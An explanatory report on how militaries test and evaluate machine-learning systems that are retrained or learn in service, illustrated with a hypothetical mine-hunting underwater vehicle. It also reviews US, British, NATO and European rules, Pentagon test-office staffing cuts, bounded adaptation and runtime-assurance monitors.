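# Testing and Evaluating Military AI Systems That Learn and Adapt, in Low Earth Orbit, Under Water and Underground

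## What military testing assumes, and what learning changes

Test and evaluation means gathering data on how a system behaves under stated conditions and judging those data against stated criteria. Armed forces do it to learn what equipment can do, and where it fails, before people have to depend on it. The results inform decisions about whether to buy the equipment, how to use it and what to repair first.

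More and more military equipment contains machine learning. Programmers write the rules for ordinary software, whereas in machine learning a training procedure adjusts a large set of numbers, called parameters, until the model gives acceptable answers on a set of examples. Engineers can retrain the model after testing, and in some designs the parameters keep changing while the system is in use, so the system in service may differ from the one the testers examined. Most public documents on this problem come from the United States.

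### The terms, on one vehicle

In this hypothetical example, a navy uses an uncrewed underwater vehicle to search a shipping channel for mines. The US Navy has real programmes of the same kind. The vehicle travels back and forth above the seabed, sends pulses of sound to both sides and builds an image from the echoes. An object that stands out in the image is called a contact. A trained classifier labels each contact as mine-like or harmless, and the vehicle makes a second pass over the mine-like ones. When it surfaces, the crew of a support ship downloads the list of contacts and decides where to send divers.

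Developmental testing takes place during design and build, to find faults and check technical requirements. For a mine-hunting underwater vehicle, engineers put the hull in a pressure tank, measure how far the navigation drifts in an hour, and run the classifier on recorded sonar images that they kept out of its training. In operational testing, typical users work with the system in realistic conditions to see whether it can do its mission. Sailors launch the vehicle from an ordinary ship, in real currents and traffic, against dummy mines that another team has tried to hide. The US Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024) requires operational tests to use a system that represents the production or fielded version, so a laboratory prototype does not qualify.

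The US Air Force has traditionally run developmental and operational testing as separate phases. In *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a committee of the US National Academies describes how, in the Department of the Air Force (DAF), a design that passes developmental tests goes on to operational ones, and a design that fails there goes back to the engineers. According to *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (2024), such a sequence depends on nobody necessarily having to revisit a phase once the system has passed it. That is reasonable for a hull, but less so for a classifier that has changed since its last test.

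The test article is the exact version of the system that testers tested. For the underwater vehicle, this means the hull and sonar, the software, the classifier's parameters, and any maps or records of old contacts in its memory at the time. Two vehicles with identical hulls but different parameters are different test articles. The operating envelope is the declared range of conditions and tasks for which the navy intends to trust the system. It might cover sandy and rocky seabeds, depths of 10 to 60 metres, currents under two knots and a list of mine types.

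To score the vehicle, testers need ground truth, independent knowledge of what was really there. They get it by recording the position of every dummy mine they lay and by sending a diver or a camera to whatever else the classifier flags. A measure of performance is a technical score for one component or function, such as the share of dummy mines that the classifier labels correctly. A measure of effectiveness is a score for how far the mission achieved its purpose, which here means how soon ships could use the channel and at what remaining risk. A system can score well on the first and poorly on the second. A classifier that catches 95 of 100 dummy mines but also flags 2,000 rocks has a high detection rate, but divers may need so long to check the rocks that the channel stays shut. The Department of Defense accordingly defines operational effectiveness by what a unit equipped with the system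 can accomplish.

### From a sample of trials to behaviour in service

Suppose testers take one vehicle past dummy mines 200 times, and its classifier labels the mine correctly on 180 of those passes. The navy mainly wants to use this result to predict how well other vehicles of the type will do next year, in a channel that nobody has yet searched.

Let p(a, c) be the probability that article a labels a mine correctly in conditions c. The trials give an estimate of 0.9 for the average of p(a, c) over the conditions the testers chose. The navy needs p(a′, c′), where a′ is a vehicle in service and c′ is the conditions of its mission. Anyone who uses 0.9 as an estimate of p(a′, c′) assumes that a′ behaves as a did and that the trials sampled conditions like c′ in roughly the right proportions.

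The proportions of sand and rock matter even when the vehicle is the same. Say the 180 successes were 144 in 150 passes over sand (96%) and 36 in 50 passes over rock (72%). In a channel that is four-fifths rock, the expected success rate is 0.2 × 0.96 + 0.8 × 0.72, or about 77%, although both kinds of seabed lie inside the envelope. Statistics can put limits on the error from having only 200 passes, but no number of further passes with the old article will show whether a′ still behaves like a.

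Engineers have good grounds for the step from a to a′ with conventional equipment, because a factory builds each unit to the same drawings and the units wear out slowly. *Pairing Bayesian Methods and Systems Theory to Enable Test and Evaluation* (Wach, Krometis and colleagues, 2022) notes that people expect a traditional system to decline steadily with age, whereas a learning-based system changes constantly. Physics also supports the step. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives the example of an aircraft, whose envelope testers can state as a range of altitudes, speeds and weather. Behaviour generally changes smoothly inside that range, and engineers know the exceptions, such as near the speed of sound. A few well-chosen test points can therefore represent the space between them.

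A classifier gives no such assurance, even with its parameters frozen. Very small differences in input can produce sharply different outputs, and according to the same guidebook, the regions of unacceptable performance may be scattered through the envelope instead of lying along its edge. In most cases no theory predicts where they are, so standard experimental designs, which interpolate between tested points, tend to make the system look more predictable than it is. Testers also cannot cover every condition. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) estimates that the possible combinations of weather, terrain, clutter, threats and teammates could easily number in the billions or trillions. Test results therefore support a weaker inference about a learned system even on the day of the test, before anything has changed.

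Testers also often work with stand-ins, such as a dummy mine for a real one or a training area for a defended coast. Wach and colleagues tried to make this substitution explicit. They flew two commercial drones side by side over a street, one with a 5-megapixel camera to represent a prototype and one with a 21-megapixel camera to represent an early production model, and used the same image-recognition software to pick out passing cars through both. In their framework, success with the cheaper drone counts as evidence about the more expensive one, and the strength of that evidence depends on how alike the two systems and the two missions are. Their article describes the method but gives no detection rates, so how much confidence a given stand-in justifies remains open.

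### Four kinds of change

Retraining, online learning and accumulated state make a′ differ from a. Changes in the environment or the mission alter c′, even if the vehicle stays the same.

In retraining, engineers change the model away from operations and release the result as a new version. After a poor season over rock, the navy's engineers add the season's sonar images to the training data, train the classifier again and issue version 2. Testers repeat the 200 passes. The new version labels 44 of 50 mines correctly over rock, up from 36, and 135 of 150 over sand, down from 144. The overall score barely changes, from 180 to 179, but the vehicle is now worse for a crew that works only over sand. In ordinary software, a tester can often argue that a module still works because nobody changed it. Testers can't rely on that argument after retraining, which can shift parameters throughout the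 model.

The advantage of retraining is that it gives testers time to run a regression test before the new version enters the water, repeating earlier tests to see whether anything got worse. That time is shrinking. Defense Daily's *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced Retraining Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs* reports that the US Navy and the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, cut the time for updating underwater recognition models from six months to a few days, and that the Navy used the new tools at an exercise in autumn 2023. The work, called Project AMMO, began with mine countermeasures and has since widened, as Axios reported in *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push* (2025). A few days is enough to rerun tests on a library of recorded sonar images, but hardly enough to lay a field of dummy mines and search it again.

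Online learning, which US guidance also calls dynamic learning, means that the parameters change while the system is in use. Suppose the vehicle adjusts its classifier whenever it makes a second pass over a contact. If the closer image looks like a boulder, the classifier becomes less likely to flag similar echoes. After a week among boulders, false alarms have dropped, as the designers intended, but the classifier may also have become worse at flagging mines that resemble boulders. No tester has examined the parameters now in use, and a sister vehicle that spent the week over sand has different ones. The feedback is also weak because it comes from the vehicle's own sensors, so if the second pass misidentifies an object, the classifier learns from the error.

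The Department of Defense's autonomy guidebook gives a comparable example on land. A vehicle that once got stuck on fallen branches might adapt by avoiding brown surfaces. Observers could barely notice this change, yet it could affect how the vehicle moves over any other brown ground. The guidebook calls test results for such a system a "snapshot". It also warns of catastrophic forgetting, in which new learning displaces old abilities, especially for situations that are rare and important. Encountering a mine in a channel full of rocks is one such situation.

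Accumulated state is harder to notice because the parameters stay fixed while stored memory or context changes what the system does. The underwater vehicle might, for example, keep a map of earlier contacts so that it can concentrate on new ones. If it logged an oil drum as harmless in March and someone laid a mine against the drum in April, the vehicle would match the echo to its map and skip the second pass that a vehicle with an empty memory would make. Its parameter files from the two months would be identical. The Department of Defense describes a similar arrangement in a sample undersea vehicle, where target recognition and change detection combine new sensor readings with the system's "memory". Testers could wipe the memory before each trial to make the results repeatable, but they would then be testing a vehicle that no crew uses, because the map is a large part of its value.

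Finally, the surroundings or the task can change while the system stays the same. The U.S. Navy's *Automatic Target Recognition (ATR) in Complex Underwater Environments*, a call for research proposals, reports that existing recognition software, built for uniform seabeds with little marine life, performs worse in coastal waters where animals clutter the sonar picture. The enemy's equipment also varies. In *US Navy signs deal with AI firm for training underwater drones*, Tom's Hardware relays an example that the chief executive of Domino, which holds the Navy contract, gave to another news outlet, in which vehicles trained on Russian mines in the Baltic might then have to go to the Strait of Hormuz. He has a commercial interest in the problem, but the Navy described the same difficulty in its call.

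Missions also changed long before machine learning. The Department of Defense gives the example of the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb for static targets such as buildings, which aircrews learned to use against moving vehicles. Those crews could judge whether the new technique worked. If the navy asks its mine-hunting vehicle to look for damaged cables instead, no operator is continuously available to judge how well it does, so testers must do much of the work of showing that it can do the new job.

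Most fielded military systems that contain machine learning change when developers retrain them. Online learning in service is still uncommon. The US Department of Defense's autonomy guidebook of September 2025 treats it as a long-term goal and describes its difficulties as "not yet widespread". For most test teams, the pressing problem is testing a stream of new versions. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) already requires operational test plans to state when, how and how often developers train the models.

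Freezing the model would remove that problem and keep the classifier closer to the version that was tested, but the seabed, the mines and the enemy's tactics would still differ more and more from the test conditions. Such changes are a common reason for retraining. They are also the main argument for online learning, because in a fast-changing fight a system that adapts well could have an advantage over one whose responses stay predictable.

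### Orbit and the sub-surface as demanding cases

Each of these changes is harder to follow in low Earth orbit, up to about 2,000 kilometres above the ground, and in the sub-surface, which here means mainly under water but also underground, in tunnels, caves and mines. Contact is intermittent in both settings, because a satellite soon passes out of range of a ground station and radio hardly penetrates seawater or rock. Many commercial tools for monitoring and retraining models are designed for a constant, fast connection. The National Academies committee found that most Air Force operations lack one even without those obstacles, and it expected that units far forward would probably have to do some retraining and retesting themselves. Recovery is often impossible. Engineers can seldom bring a satellite back to read its memory, and a vehicle that fails on the seabed may stay there with the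 evidence of why it failed. Conditions shift from one mission to the next, and under water sometimes within a single run. Ground truth is also scarce. On a test range the team knows where it laid every dummy mine, but in a real channel the crew can only send divers to the contacts the vehicle flagged and has no list of the mines it missed.

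## Which rules apply, and why they say little about learning

Directives, instructions and manuals bind the US armed services and the offices that run weapons programmes, while guidebooks give advice that test teams may choose not to follow. The recent documents on AI all tell testers to expect the system to change, but none gives a step-by-step procedure for testing a model that keeps learning in service.

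### The manual for operational tests

The most relevant binding document is Manual 5000.101, which the Department of Defense issued in December 2024 for operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. It focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples labeled with the right answer, because test procedures for this technique are the most mature. It excludes generative AI, which produces text, images or plans, and reinforcement learning, in which a model makes sequences of choices and learns from how well they turn out. The department intends to extend the manual to these techniques when test procedures for them mature.

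This boundary depends on how a model learns, not on whether it keeps learning after delivery. If the mine-hunting vehicle's classifier adjusts itself after each second pass over a contact, the manual's wording still covers it, because this is a form of supervised learning and the scope also mentions "adaptive algorithms". If engineers use reinforcement learning to teach the vehicle an efficient search pattern and then freeze the result, the manual does not cover that part, even though it no longer changes. A tester therefore can't tell from the scope whether online learning has an approved test procedure.

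The manual does set requirements for testing a system that changes. Test plans must identify what regression testing follows each round of training, and how changes in performance relate to earlier tests. The programme manager must set criteria that trigger more testing after fielding. Test organisations must make it possible to detect data drift early and to return to an earlier version if the new one does not behave as intended. Planners should also allow for the fact that the same training data can produce different models on different runs, so even repeating the old training may create a new test article.

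It leaves open how to do these things. It does not set the drop in performance that should trigger a test, the number of trials for a changed model, or a method for comparing two vehicles that have learned from different seabeds. A team could give weak answers on all three points and still comply with the wording.

Much then depends on who reads the plan. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose Pentagon office oversees operational testing independently of the services, must approve any exception to the manual, but only for programmes on the office's oversight list. For other programmes, each service applies the manual through its own test agency.

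### Advice for developmental testers

The Department of Defense published its guidebook on developmental testing of AI-enabled systems in February 2025. It leaves generative AI and a fuller discussion of reinforcement learning to later releases. It also postpones detail on how to validate data and models until the department and the services have expanded their own policies and standards.

The autonomous systems guidebook that the Department of Defense issued in September 2025 covers online learning under its own heading, in less than three of its nearly 200 pages. Besides the warnings about snapshots and forgetting, the passage lists nine methods that can help, including continuous testing, adversarial testing and runtime assurance, in which a separate monitor switches control to a simpler, trusted backup when the learned component nears a safety limit. The guidebook recommends all nine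 for other problems too, and the passage does not explain how to adapt them to a model that changes between tests. It does note that the difficulty grows when nobody can easily run a regression test on the system, as is normal for a satellite in orbit or a vehicle on a long mission under water.

Neither guidebook appears to have a successor yet. The Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* lists a new requirements process in January 2026 and an amended acquisition instruction in April, but no newer edition of the February 2025 guidebook. The log is weak evidence, because the same run of entries omits the September 2025 guidebook.

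### The directive on autonomous weapons

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, is binding and deals with change more directly. After a weapon has passed its initial operational test, changes to it must go through verification and testing again, including a regression test to confirm that critical safety features have not degraded. Officials must monitor whether a new design or environment requires further tests. Senior officials must review a weapon again if it is substantially modified.

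These rules suit a weapon that receives a new software version twice a year. They are hard to interpret for a model that adjusts itself every day, since each adjustment is literally a change and no panel of senior officials could meet over each one. The directive does not define how much learning counts as a substantial modification. It also excludes unarmed platforms, such as a vehicle that only reports suspected mines or a satellite that only takes pictures. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the directive has no specific testing protocols for AI.

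The 2023 text may change. On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* gave the Secretary of War (the administration's new title for the defence secretary) 90 days to update the directive, and required a review every year after that. One of the stated aims, as quoted by the office of Senator Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, is to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". In a letter a week after the memorandum, Gallego (2026) asked how the department would limit the risks if a revision compressed testing.

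Others want the update to widen the directive. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that software which combines sensor feeds and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right, which would bring many more learned models under the directive's testing rules. Congress is also considering new rules. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a detailed Senate draft and a less detailed House draft that leaves more to the Pentagon, and says final passage is uncertain. The update to the directive was still pending in July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* called for tighter definitions. The deadline for the update was in early September, so a programme office should check which version is in force before relying on the 2023 wording.

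### British, NATO and European aviation documents

Britain's main text, the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, is a governance document. Under it, named people are responsible for an AI system's risks throughout its life, and teams are expected to verify and validate what they build but largely choose their own test methods. A British team with a self-adjusting sonar classifier would know who has to accept the risk but would still have to work out how to measure it.

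NATO's guidance is more general. Its members adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021, and the one on reliability calls for testing and assurance within well-defined uses across a system's life cycle. The alliance's revised AI strategy of 2024 aims for a testing and evaluation network shared by the allies. That could eventually give them common methods, but neither the principle nor the planned network specifies which tests a range should run.

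European civil aviation has the most technically detailed rules and the clearest limit on what they cover. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 concept paper on machine learning calls for evidence from applicants about the training data, the training process and the finished model. It covers models that developers train beforehand and freeze at approval, but not online learning. The agency's formal proposal, released for consultation in November 2025, built on the same approach and still excluded online learning. These rules do not bind military aircraft, but European military airworthiness authorities borrow heavily from civil practice, so military applicants are likely to face the same limit.

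### Why the gap persists

The American, British and European bodies differ in law, money and staff, yet their rules leave out about the same things. This suggests that the underlying cause is a lack of agreed methods. The dates support this. The Pentagon published Manual 5000.101 and the first guidebook before it cut its test office in May 2025 and adopted its present AI strategy in January 2026, so neither event can have caused the exclusions.

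A little notation shows why methods are hard to find. A frozen classifier is one function, and testers sample its behaviour. In a classifier that learns online, the parameters after the nth contact, θₙ, depend on the previous parameters and on the new contact xₙ, through some update rule U:

θₙ = U(θₙ₋₁, xₙ)

The classifier in use depends on everything the vehicle has met so far. If contacts come in ten types and the order matters, 20 contacts can arrive in 10²⁰ sequences, and each may produce a different classifier. Many of those classifiers will behave almost alike, but testers would have to show that. They need evidence about how the update rule behaves across sequences that nobody has observed, which standard test designs do not provide.

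Requirements are also a problem because buyers write them for finished products. A contract may ask for a certain detection rate only at delivery, which leaves testers with no requirement to check a year later. The Department of Defense concedes in its autonomy guidebook that requirements for autonomous behaviour are often too broad, too narrow or untestable, and that a mission may change during development, making tests based on the original requirements somewhat obsolete.

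The wider acquisition rules have a similar weakness. In December 2025 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal departments for Congress, found that the policies governing most weapons spending largely omitted practices such as involving testers early. Senator Warren's office (2026) cites the finding in an August letter to the defence secretary and adds that the department had acted on none of the GAO's 13 recommendations. The requirements process that took effect in January 2026 might help if it leads buyers to specify how a system may change as well as how it must perform at delivery.

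Testers also need the model's parameters and training data, which belong to the developer. Manual 5000.101 tells programme managers to secure the training data, the trained models and the associated rights, and asks test organisations to help write access into contracts. An office that has already bought a classifier as a sealed product can't give testers this material, because it doesn't own it. Testers need the parameters to confirm that the model on the vehicle is the one they examined in the laboratory, and the training data to rule out that the developer trained the model on the images they plan to use as a test. The manual addresses the second problem with a separate set of test data that developers never see. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) urged agencies to collect and apply lessons from their AI purchases, which would at least let new offices draw on earlier negotiations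 over data rights.

The manual requires every test planning group to include experts in learning models, but people who understand both weapons testing and machine learning are scarce, and the Pentagon does not know how many it has. The GAO recommended that the Pentagon fully define and identify its AI workforce. The Pentagon planned to assign codes to the relevant jobs by September 2026, but said it needed more money to finish. By September 2025 it had sent the GAO nothing further.

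Pressure for speed leaves less time to develop a method and increases the number of systems that reach users before one exists, but unlike these causes, it did not create the gap.

### Fewer people to apply the rules

Reviewers need experience to apply a manual that leaves so much to judgement. On 27 May 2025 the defence secretary ordered the operational test office to drop work not required by law or already done by others, and to reduce its civilian staff. Its authorised civilian posts fell from 126 to 30, according to GAO figures quoted by Senator Warren's office.

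GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), published on 30 June, shows a partial recovery in staffing. Authorised posts for naval warfare fell from 15 in May 2025 to 6 in June, then rose to 8 by January 2026. Over the same period, those for space and strategic warfare fell from 14 to 3, then rose to 9. The office had 45 authorised posts in total in January. These figures exclude military staff, and some of the posts may be vacant.

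The office also shortened its oversight list, from 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. Even so, the number of programmes per authorised civilian post rose from about 2 before the cuts to nearly 6 just after them, and was almost 4 in January 2026. The ratio is crude because some of these posts are administrative, but it agrees with what the staff told the GAO. Officers responsible for individual programmes said they had taken on more programmes, programmes in areas where they lacked expertise, or both. Once a programme leaves the list, the office no longer has to approve departures from Manual 5000.101, so the service that wants the system also decides how strictly to apply the manual.

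The list covers only a small part of the middle tier of acquisition, a route that lets programmes field equipment faster by skipping some of the usual steps. Congress gave the office $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of these programmes. By February 2026 it was overseeing 15 of roughly 110 (Scanlon, 2026, *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*). Some of the office's staff told the GAO they worried that services could use this route to avoid certain operational tests. The GAO did not report how many programmes, if any, had done so.

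The reorganisation also interrupted access to test data. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a contractor, runs the repository that holds the data, and when the department stopped work on the institute's contract, the office's staff had trouble accessing the data for about two months. Such an interruption delays the testing of ordinary equipment, but it is more serious for a system that learns, because testing one consists mostly of comparing its results with earlier ones. Without last year's data, a tester has no baseline. The GAO therefore asked whether the department needs its own repository.

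By 31 July 2026 the office had also removed all its unclassified annual reports from its website. Terrill (2026) covered the removal in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, complained about it in the August letter. They cited the law on the office, which requires an unclassified version whenever the annual report is classified or restricted. The reports gave other countries' testers and academic researchers one of the few regular accounts of how American weapons had performed in trials. Without them, outsiders will find it harder to learn which test methods work on AI.

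A different Pentagon office is supposed to supply the missing methods. Manual 5000.101 makes the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer responsible for guidance and best practice on testing AI. The office's Responsible AI Division is responsible for building trust in AI through assessment, testing and monitoring, according to the GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (14 October 2026). *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports the GAO's findings that the division had filled three of its ten authorised posts in February and that 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for responsible AI were incomplete in April 2026.

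A council meant to coordinate this work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials said other priorities, including guidance on generative AI, had kept the division from organising meetings, which is a fair explanation for a team of three. People elsewhere in the Pentagon also develop test methods, so the division's vacancies are not a measure of the whole effort.

### The Pentagon's case for speed and savings

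The Department of Defense has serious arguments for moving faster. Rivals are investing heavily in military AI, and long tests can do harm. If an enemy lays a new type of mine in March and testers approve the retrained classifier in September, crews spend six months searching with a model that may miss it. The department's autonomy guidebook lists "overly burdensome or outdated" testing as a risk because it delays useful learning systems.

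According to the May 2025 order, the changes would save more than $300 million a year. The services have their own operational test agencies, so an office in Washington that checks their work can seem redundant. The GAO found that the changes streamlined some processes.

But the auditors' other findings count against the savings argument. Senator Warren's office, citing the GAO, writes that by May 2026 the department had neither justified the reorganisation nor produced the analysis of its effects that Congress required. Without that analysis, nobody can compare the $300 million a year with the cost of repairing faults found after fielding. The argument from duplication also holds only if the service agencies remain strong, and the letter refers to the services reducing their own test capabilities. A separate GAO report of May 2026 found that the department had no plan to assess lessons from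 its civilian workforce reductions more generally.

The GAO's evidence is also limited. Much of it comes from interviews with staff of the office that lost the posts, who have an obvious stake in the findings. They described a greater risk that weapons would reach troops with undocumented shortfalls, but the auditors cited no weapon that already had. Such a case may take years to come to light, and outsiders are less likely to hear of it with fewer testers and no public reports.

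Speed and testing need not conflict. The practices that the GAO recommended in December 2025, such as involving testers early and testing in short, repeated rounds, are meant to deliver equipment sooner. They suit learning systems particularly well, because models that are retrained repeatedly need repeated small tests. But they take more of the testers' time, over more of the programme, which is hard for an office with about a third of its former civilian posts to provide.

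The conflict is greatest for the newest models. In its AI strategy of January 2026, the department aims to deploy the latest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. Most of these are generative, so the department has set its shortest deadline for a kind of AI that its operational test manual, Manual 5000.101, excludes. Thirty days might be enough to run prepared automated checks on an office assistant that drafts reports, but if a similar model were to direct an underwater vehicle, it would not be enough to plan a sea trial, book a range and score the results.

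If a model goes into use before testers know much about it, users depend on monitoring to catch what the tests missed. Since December 2024, Manual 5000.101 has required a monitoring plan for the systems it covers. Yet when the GAO asked ten Pentagon organisations about one AI project each, three were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). These ten selected projects cannot represent the 378 that the department had counted by February 2026.

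## Stating what may change, and limiting it

Before planning any trials, a tester needs to know which parts of the system can change after delivery. The Department of Defense's guidebook on AI-enabled systems lists rapid configuration changes among the reasons testers struggle to generalise from particular tests. Manual 5000.101 already calls for some of this information, such as when and how often developers train the models. A complete change record would list every part that can change. For each part, the record would state which data change it, when and how fast it changes, how far it can change, who approves the change and how to restore an earlier version.

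### A change record for the underwater vehicle

The table below shows such a record for the mine-hunting vehicle, with invented values. The vehicle's classifier gives each contact a score between 0 and 1, and the vehicle flags the contact as mine-like if the score exceeds an alarm threshold. In this design, engineers retrain the classifier ashore, and only the threshold changes under water. The vehicle raises the threshold slightly when a closer image from a second pass suggests that an alarm was false, and lowers it slightly when the image confirms the alarm.

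| Part | Data that change it | When and how fast | Bounds | Who approves | How to restore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Labelled sonar images from past missions | Ashore, up to four releases a year | Each release must pass the regression test | Programme manager | Reload the previous release |
| Alarm threshold | Images from second passes | After each second pass, by at most 0.01 | 0.40 to 0.60 | Programme manager approves the rule, crew reviews the result | Reset to 0.50 |
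| Contact map | Contacts and their labels | Throughout the mission | Entries expire after 30 days | Mission commander | Reload the map saved at launch |
| Sonar calibration | Echoes from the seabed | Every minute, by at most 0.5 decibels | Within 3 decibels of the factory setting | Sonar engineer | Return to the factory setting |
| Route planner | None | Only with new software | Fixed between releases | Programme manager | Reload the previous release |

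Nobody can approve each adjustment while the vehicle is under water, so before the mission the programme manager approves the rule for making them. The faster the threshold changes, the less useful a review after the mission is. With a step of 0.01, the threshold rises from 0.50 to its bound of 0.60 if second passes wrongly suggest false alarms ten times in a row. A vehicle that makes a second pass 40 times per mission could reach that bound in the first quarter of its search and cover the rest of the channel at its least sensitive setting. With a step of 0.002, the same 40 passes could move the threshold by at most 0.08, and the crew could correct it before the next launch.

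Restoring an earlier version is harder than the last column suggests, because the parts affect one another. Suppose the crew finds that the threshold rose too far and resets it to 0.50. The map will still mark as harmless some contacts that the vehicle would have flagged at the lower threshold, and the vehicle will skip them on the next mission unless the crew also deletes those entries. The record should therefore state which parts depend on which.

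To find the entries, the crew needs a log of every adjustment and its time. Testers need the same log to work out which test article produced a given result. In principle they can rebuild the vehicle's state at any moment from the starting version, the update rule and all the inputs in order, but only if the software does exactly the same calculation each time. Saving a copy of the changed values every few minutes is simpler. If the vehicle sinks, the log is usually lost with it, which is a reason to send at least the current threshold to the ship whenever the vehicle has contact.

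*Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020), a roadmap from the Institute for Defense Analyses, recommends building such recording into the system from the start. Testers could then collect data from exercises and operational missions as well as from formal trials. The roadmap also recommends that the government's rights cover the system's learning processes. Without those rights, a navy would have to rely on the developer's own account for most of the entries in the table.

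### Four design choices

Whoever fills in the record also chooses how much the system may change. The simplest choice is to freeze everything. Testers then examine one test article, every vehicle in the fleet matches it, and the evidence remains valid until conditions change. The drawback is that a frozen classifier that cannot recognise a new type of mine will keep missing it in the field until someone replaces the model.

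Releasing retrained versions shortens that delay to weeks or months, but testing must be repeated for each one. If a full sea trial takes three weeks, four releases a year need 12 weeks on the range and monthly releases need 36, which few test teams could manage. Teams usually compromise by running every release on recorded images and keeping sea trials for larger changes. All the vehicles still carry the same version, so what testers learn from one applies to the others.

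Online learning within bounds lets the vehicle adapt during a mission. How much testing it adds depends on what the engineers bound. The alarm threshold is an easy case because raising it can only remove alarms and lowering it can only add them. If the threshold must stay between 0.40 and 0.60, testers can cover the whole range by running a set of recorded images twice, at 0.60 to find the lowest detection rate that learning could produce on those images and at 0.40 to find the highest number of false alarms.

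Testing every combination of parameter limits quickly becomes impractical as more parameters adapt. Twenty parameters, each with a lower and an upper limit, have 2²⁰ combinations of limits, or about a million, and the worst behaviour may lie between the limits. Limits on individual parameters are also a poor guide to how a large model will behave, because small shifts in many parameters can change many of its labels.

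Engineers can instead limit the behaviour directly. The vehicle could carry 500 images of mines, test its classifier on them after each update and reject any update that detects too few. Engineers should set that limit relative to the approved release, not the previous update. If the release detects 480 of the images and each update may detect one fewer than the last, 30 updates could bring the count down to 450. A fixed minimum of 475 would prevent this. The classifier might still recognise the carried images while getting worse at detecting mines that do not resemble them, so testers also need images that the vehicle never carries.

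Without bounds, the system can adapt to conditions its designers did not foresee, but it can also become worse at its task. An enemy could scatter harmless objects shaped like mines until the vehicle learned to ignore that shape, and then lay real ones. With the bounded threshold, this trick can push the threshold no further than 0.60, a setting testers have already measured. For an unbounded learner, testers can only simulate many learning histories and hope they resemble the real ones.

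Porter and colleagues suggest a method, modelled on the training of hospital doctors, for gathering evidence before giving a system more freedom. The armed forces would first field the least risky capability under supervision, while the system records what it would have done with the riskier ones. On the mine-hunting vehicle, a frozen classifier could make the decisions while a learning copy labelled the same contacts without affecting the search. The navy could compare the two after a season. This would need little extra time at sea, but the comparison would be incomplete because the learning copy never directed the search.

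For mine hunting, the strongest case is for releasing retrained versions and allowing one or two bounded adjustments whose effects engineers understand. Unbounded learning is hard to defend there because one missed mine can sink a ship. It is easier to defend for a task whose errors do little harm and are quickly noticed, such as choosing which photographs to send to an analyst first.

### Runtime assurance, step by step

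Bounds of this kind limit how far the learned component can change. Runtime assurance limits what the vehicle can do, whatever has happened to the learned component. *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (2021) defines it as a filter on the output of a primary controller, which lets designers treat safety separately from performance. Suppose a learned controller steers the underwater vehicle near a harbour wall. Several times a second, the following happens:

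1. The learned controller proposes a command, such as holding the present course at 2 metres per second.
2. The monitor takes the vehicle's position and speed from the sensors and predicts where the command would bring it by the next check.
3. The switching rule lets the command through only if the backup could still stop the vehicle short of the wall from there.
4. Otherwise the backup takes over. It is a short, fixed program that reverses the thrusters.
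5. The learned controller regains control once the vehicle is well clear of the wall. The margin for handing control back is larger than the margin for taking it away, so that control does not flip to and fro.

The safety condition uses two sets of states, each state being a position and a speed. The safe set S contains every state in which the vehicle has not hit the wall. The recovery region R contains the states from which the backup can keep the vehicle inside S from then on. R is smaller than S. For example, a vehicle 5 metres from the wall at 2 metres per second is still in S, but it may no longer be able to stop in time.

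The vehicle stays safe if it starts in R and the monitor passes a command only when every state that could result, allowing for the worst expected current and sensor error, lies in R. The vehicle then never leaves R while the learned controller is in charge. If the backup has to take over, it starts from a state in R, so by the definition of R it can keep the vehicle in S.

This safety argument does not depend on how the learned controller picks its commands, so engineers can retrain the controller, or let it learn at sea, without invalidating the evidence. Testers need to gather that evidence again only after a change to the monitor, the backup, the sensors or the vehicle's ability to brake.

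Stopping distance shows how the numbers work. Let v be the speed, t the delay before the thrusters reverse and a the rate of braking. The vehicle needs

d = vt + v²/(2a)

At 2 metres per second, with a delay of 1 second and braking of 0.2 metres per second squared, the stopping distance d is 12 metres, with 2 metres covered during the delay and 10 while braking. If the sonar can misjudge the distance to the wall by 2 metres, the backup must take over by the time the measured distance falls to 14 metres.

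The answer is sensitive to its assumptions. If an unexpected current raises the speed over the ground to 2.5 metres per second, the vehicle needs about 18 metres to stop with the same braking. Starting 14 metres from the wall, it hits the wall at about 1.3 metres per second, even though the monitor and the backup both work as designed.

In spacecraft docking, the same calculation gives a speed limit that falls as the craft gets closer. Ignoring delay and orbital motion, a craft that can brake at 0.01 metres per second squared may close at about 0.45 metres per second from 10 metres away, but at only 0.14 metres per second from 1 metre. The 2021 docking comparison tested four filter designs in a three-dimensional docking task with velocity limits, and measured the computing time each needed.

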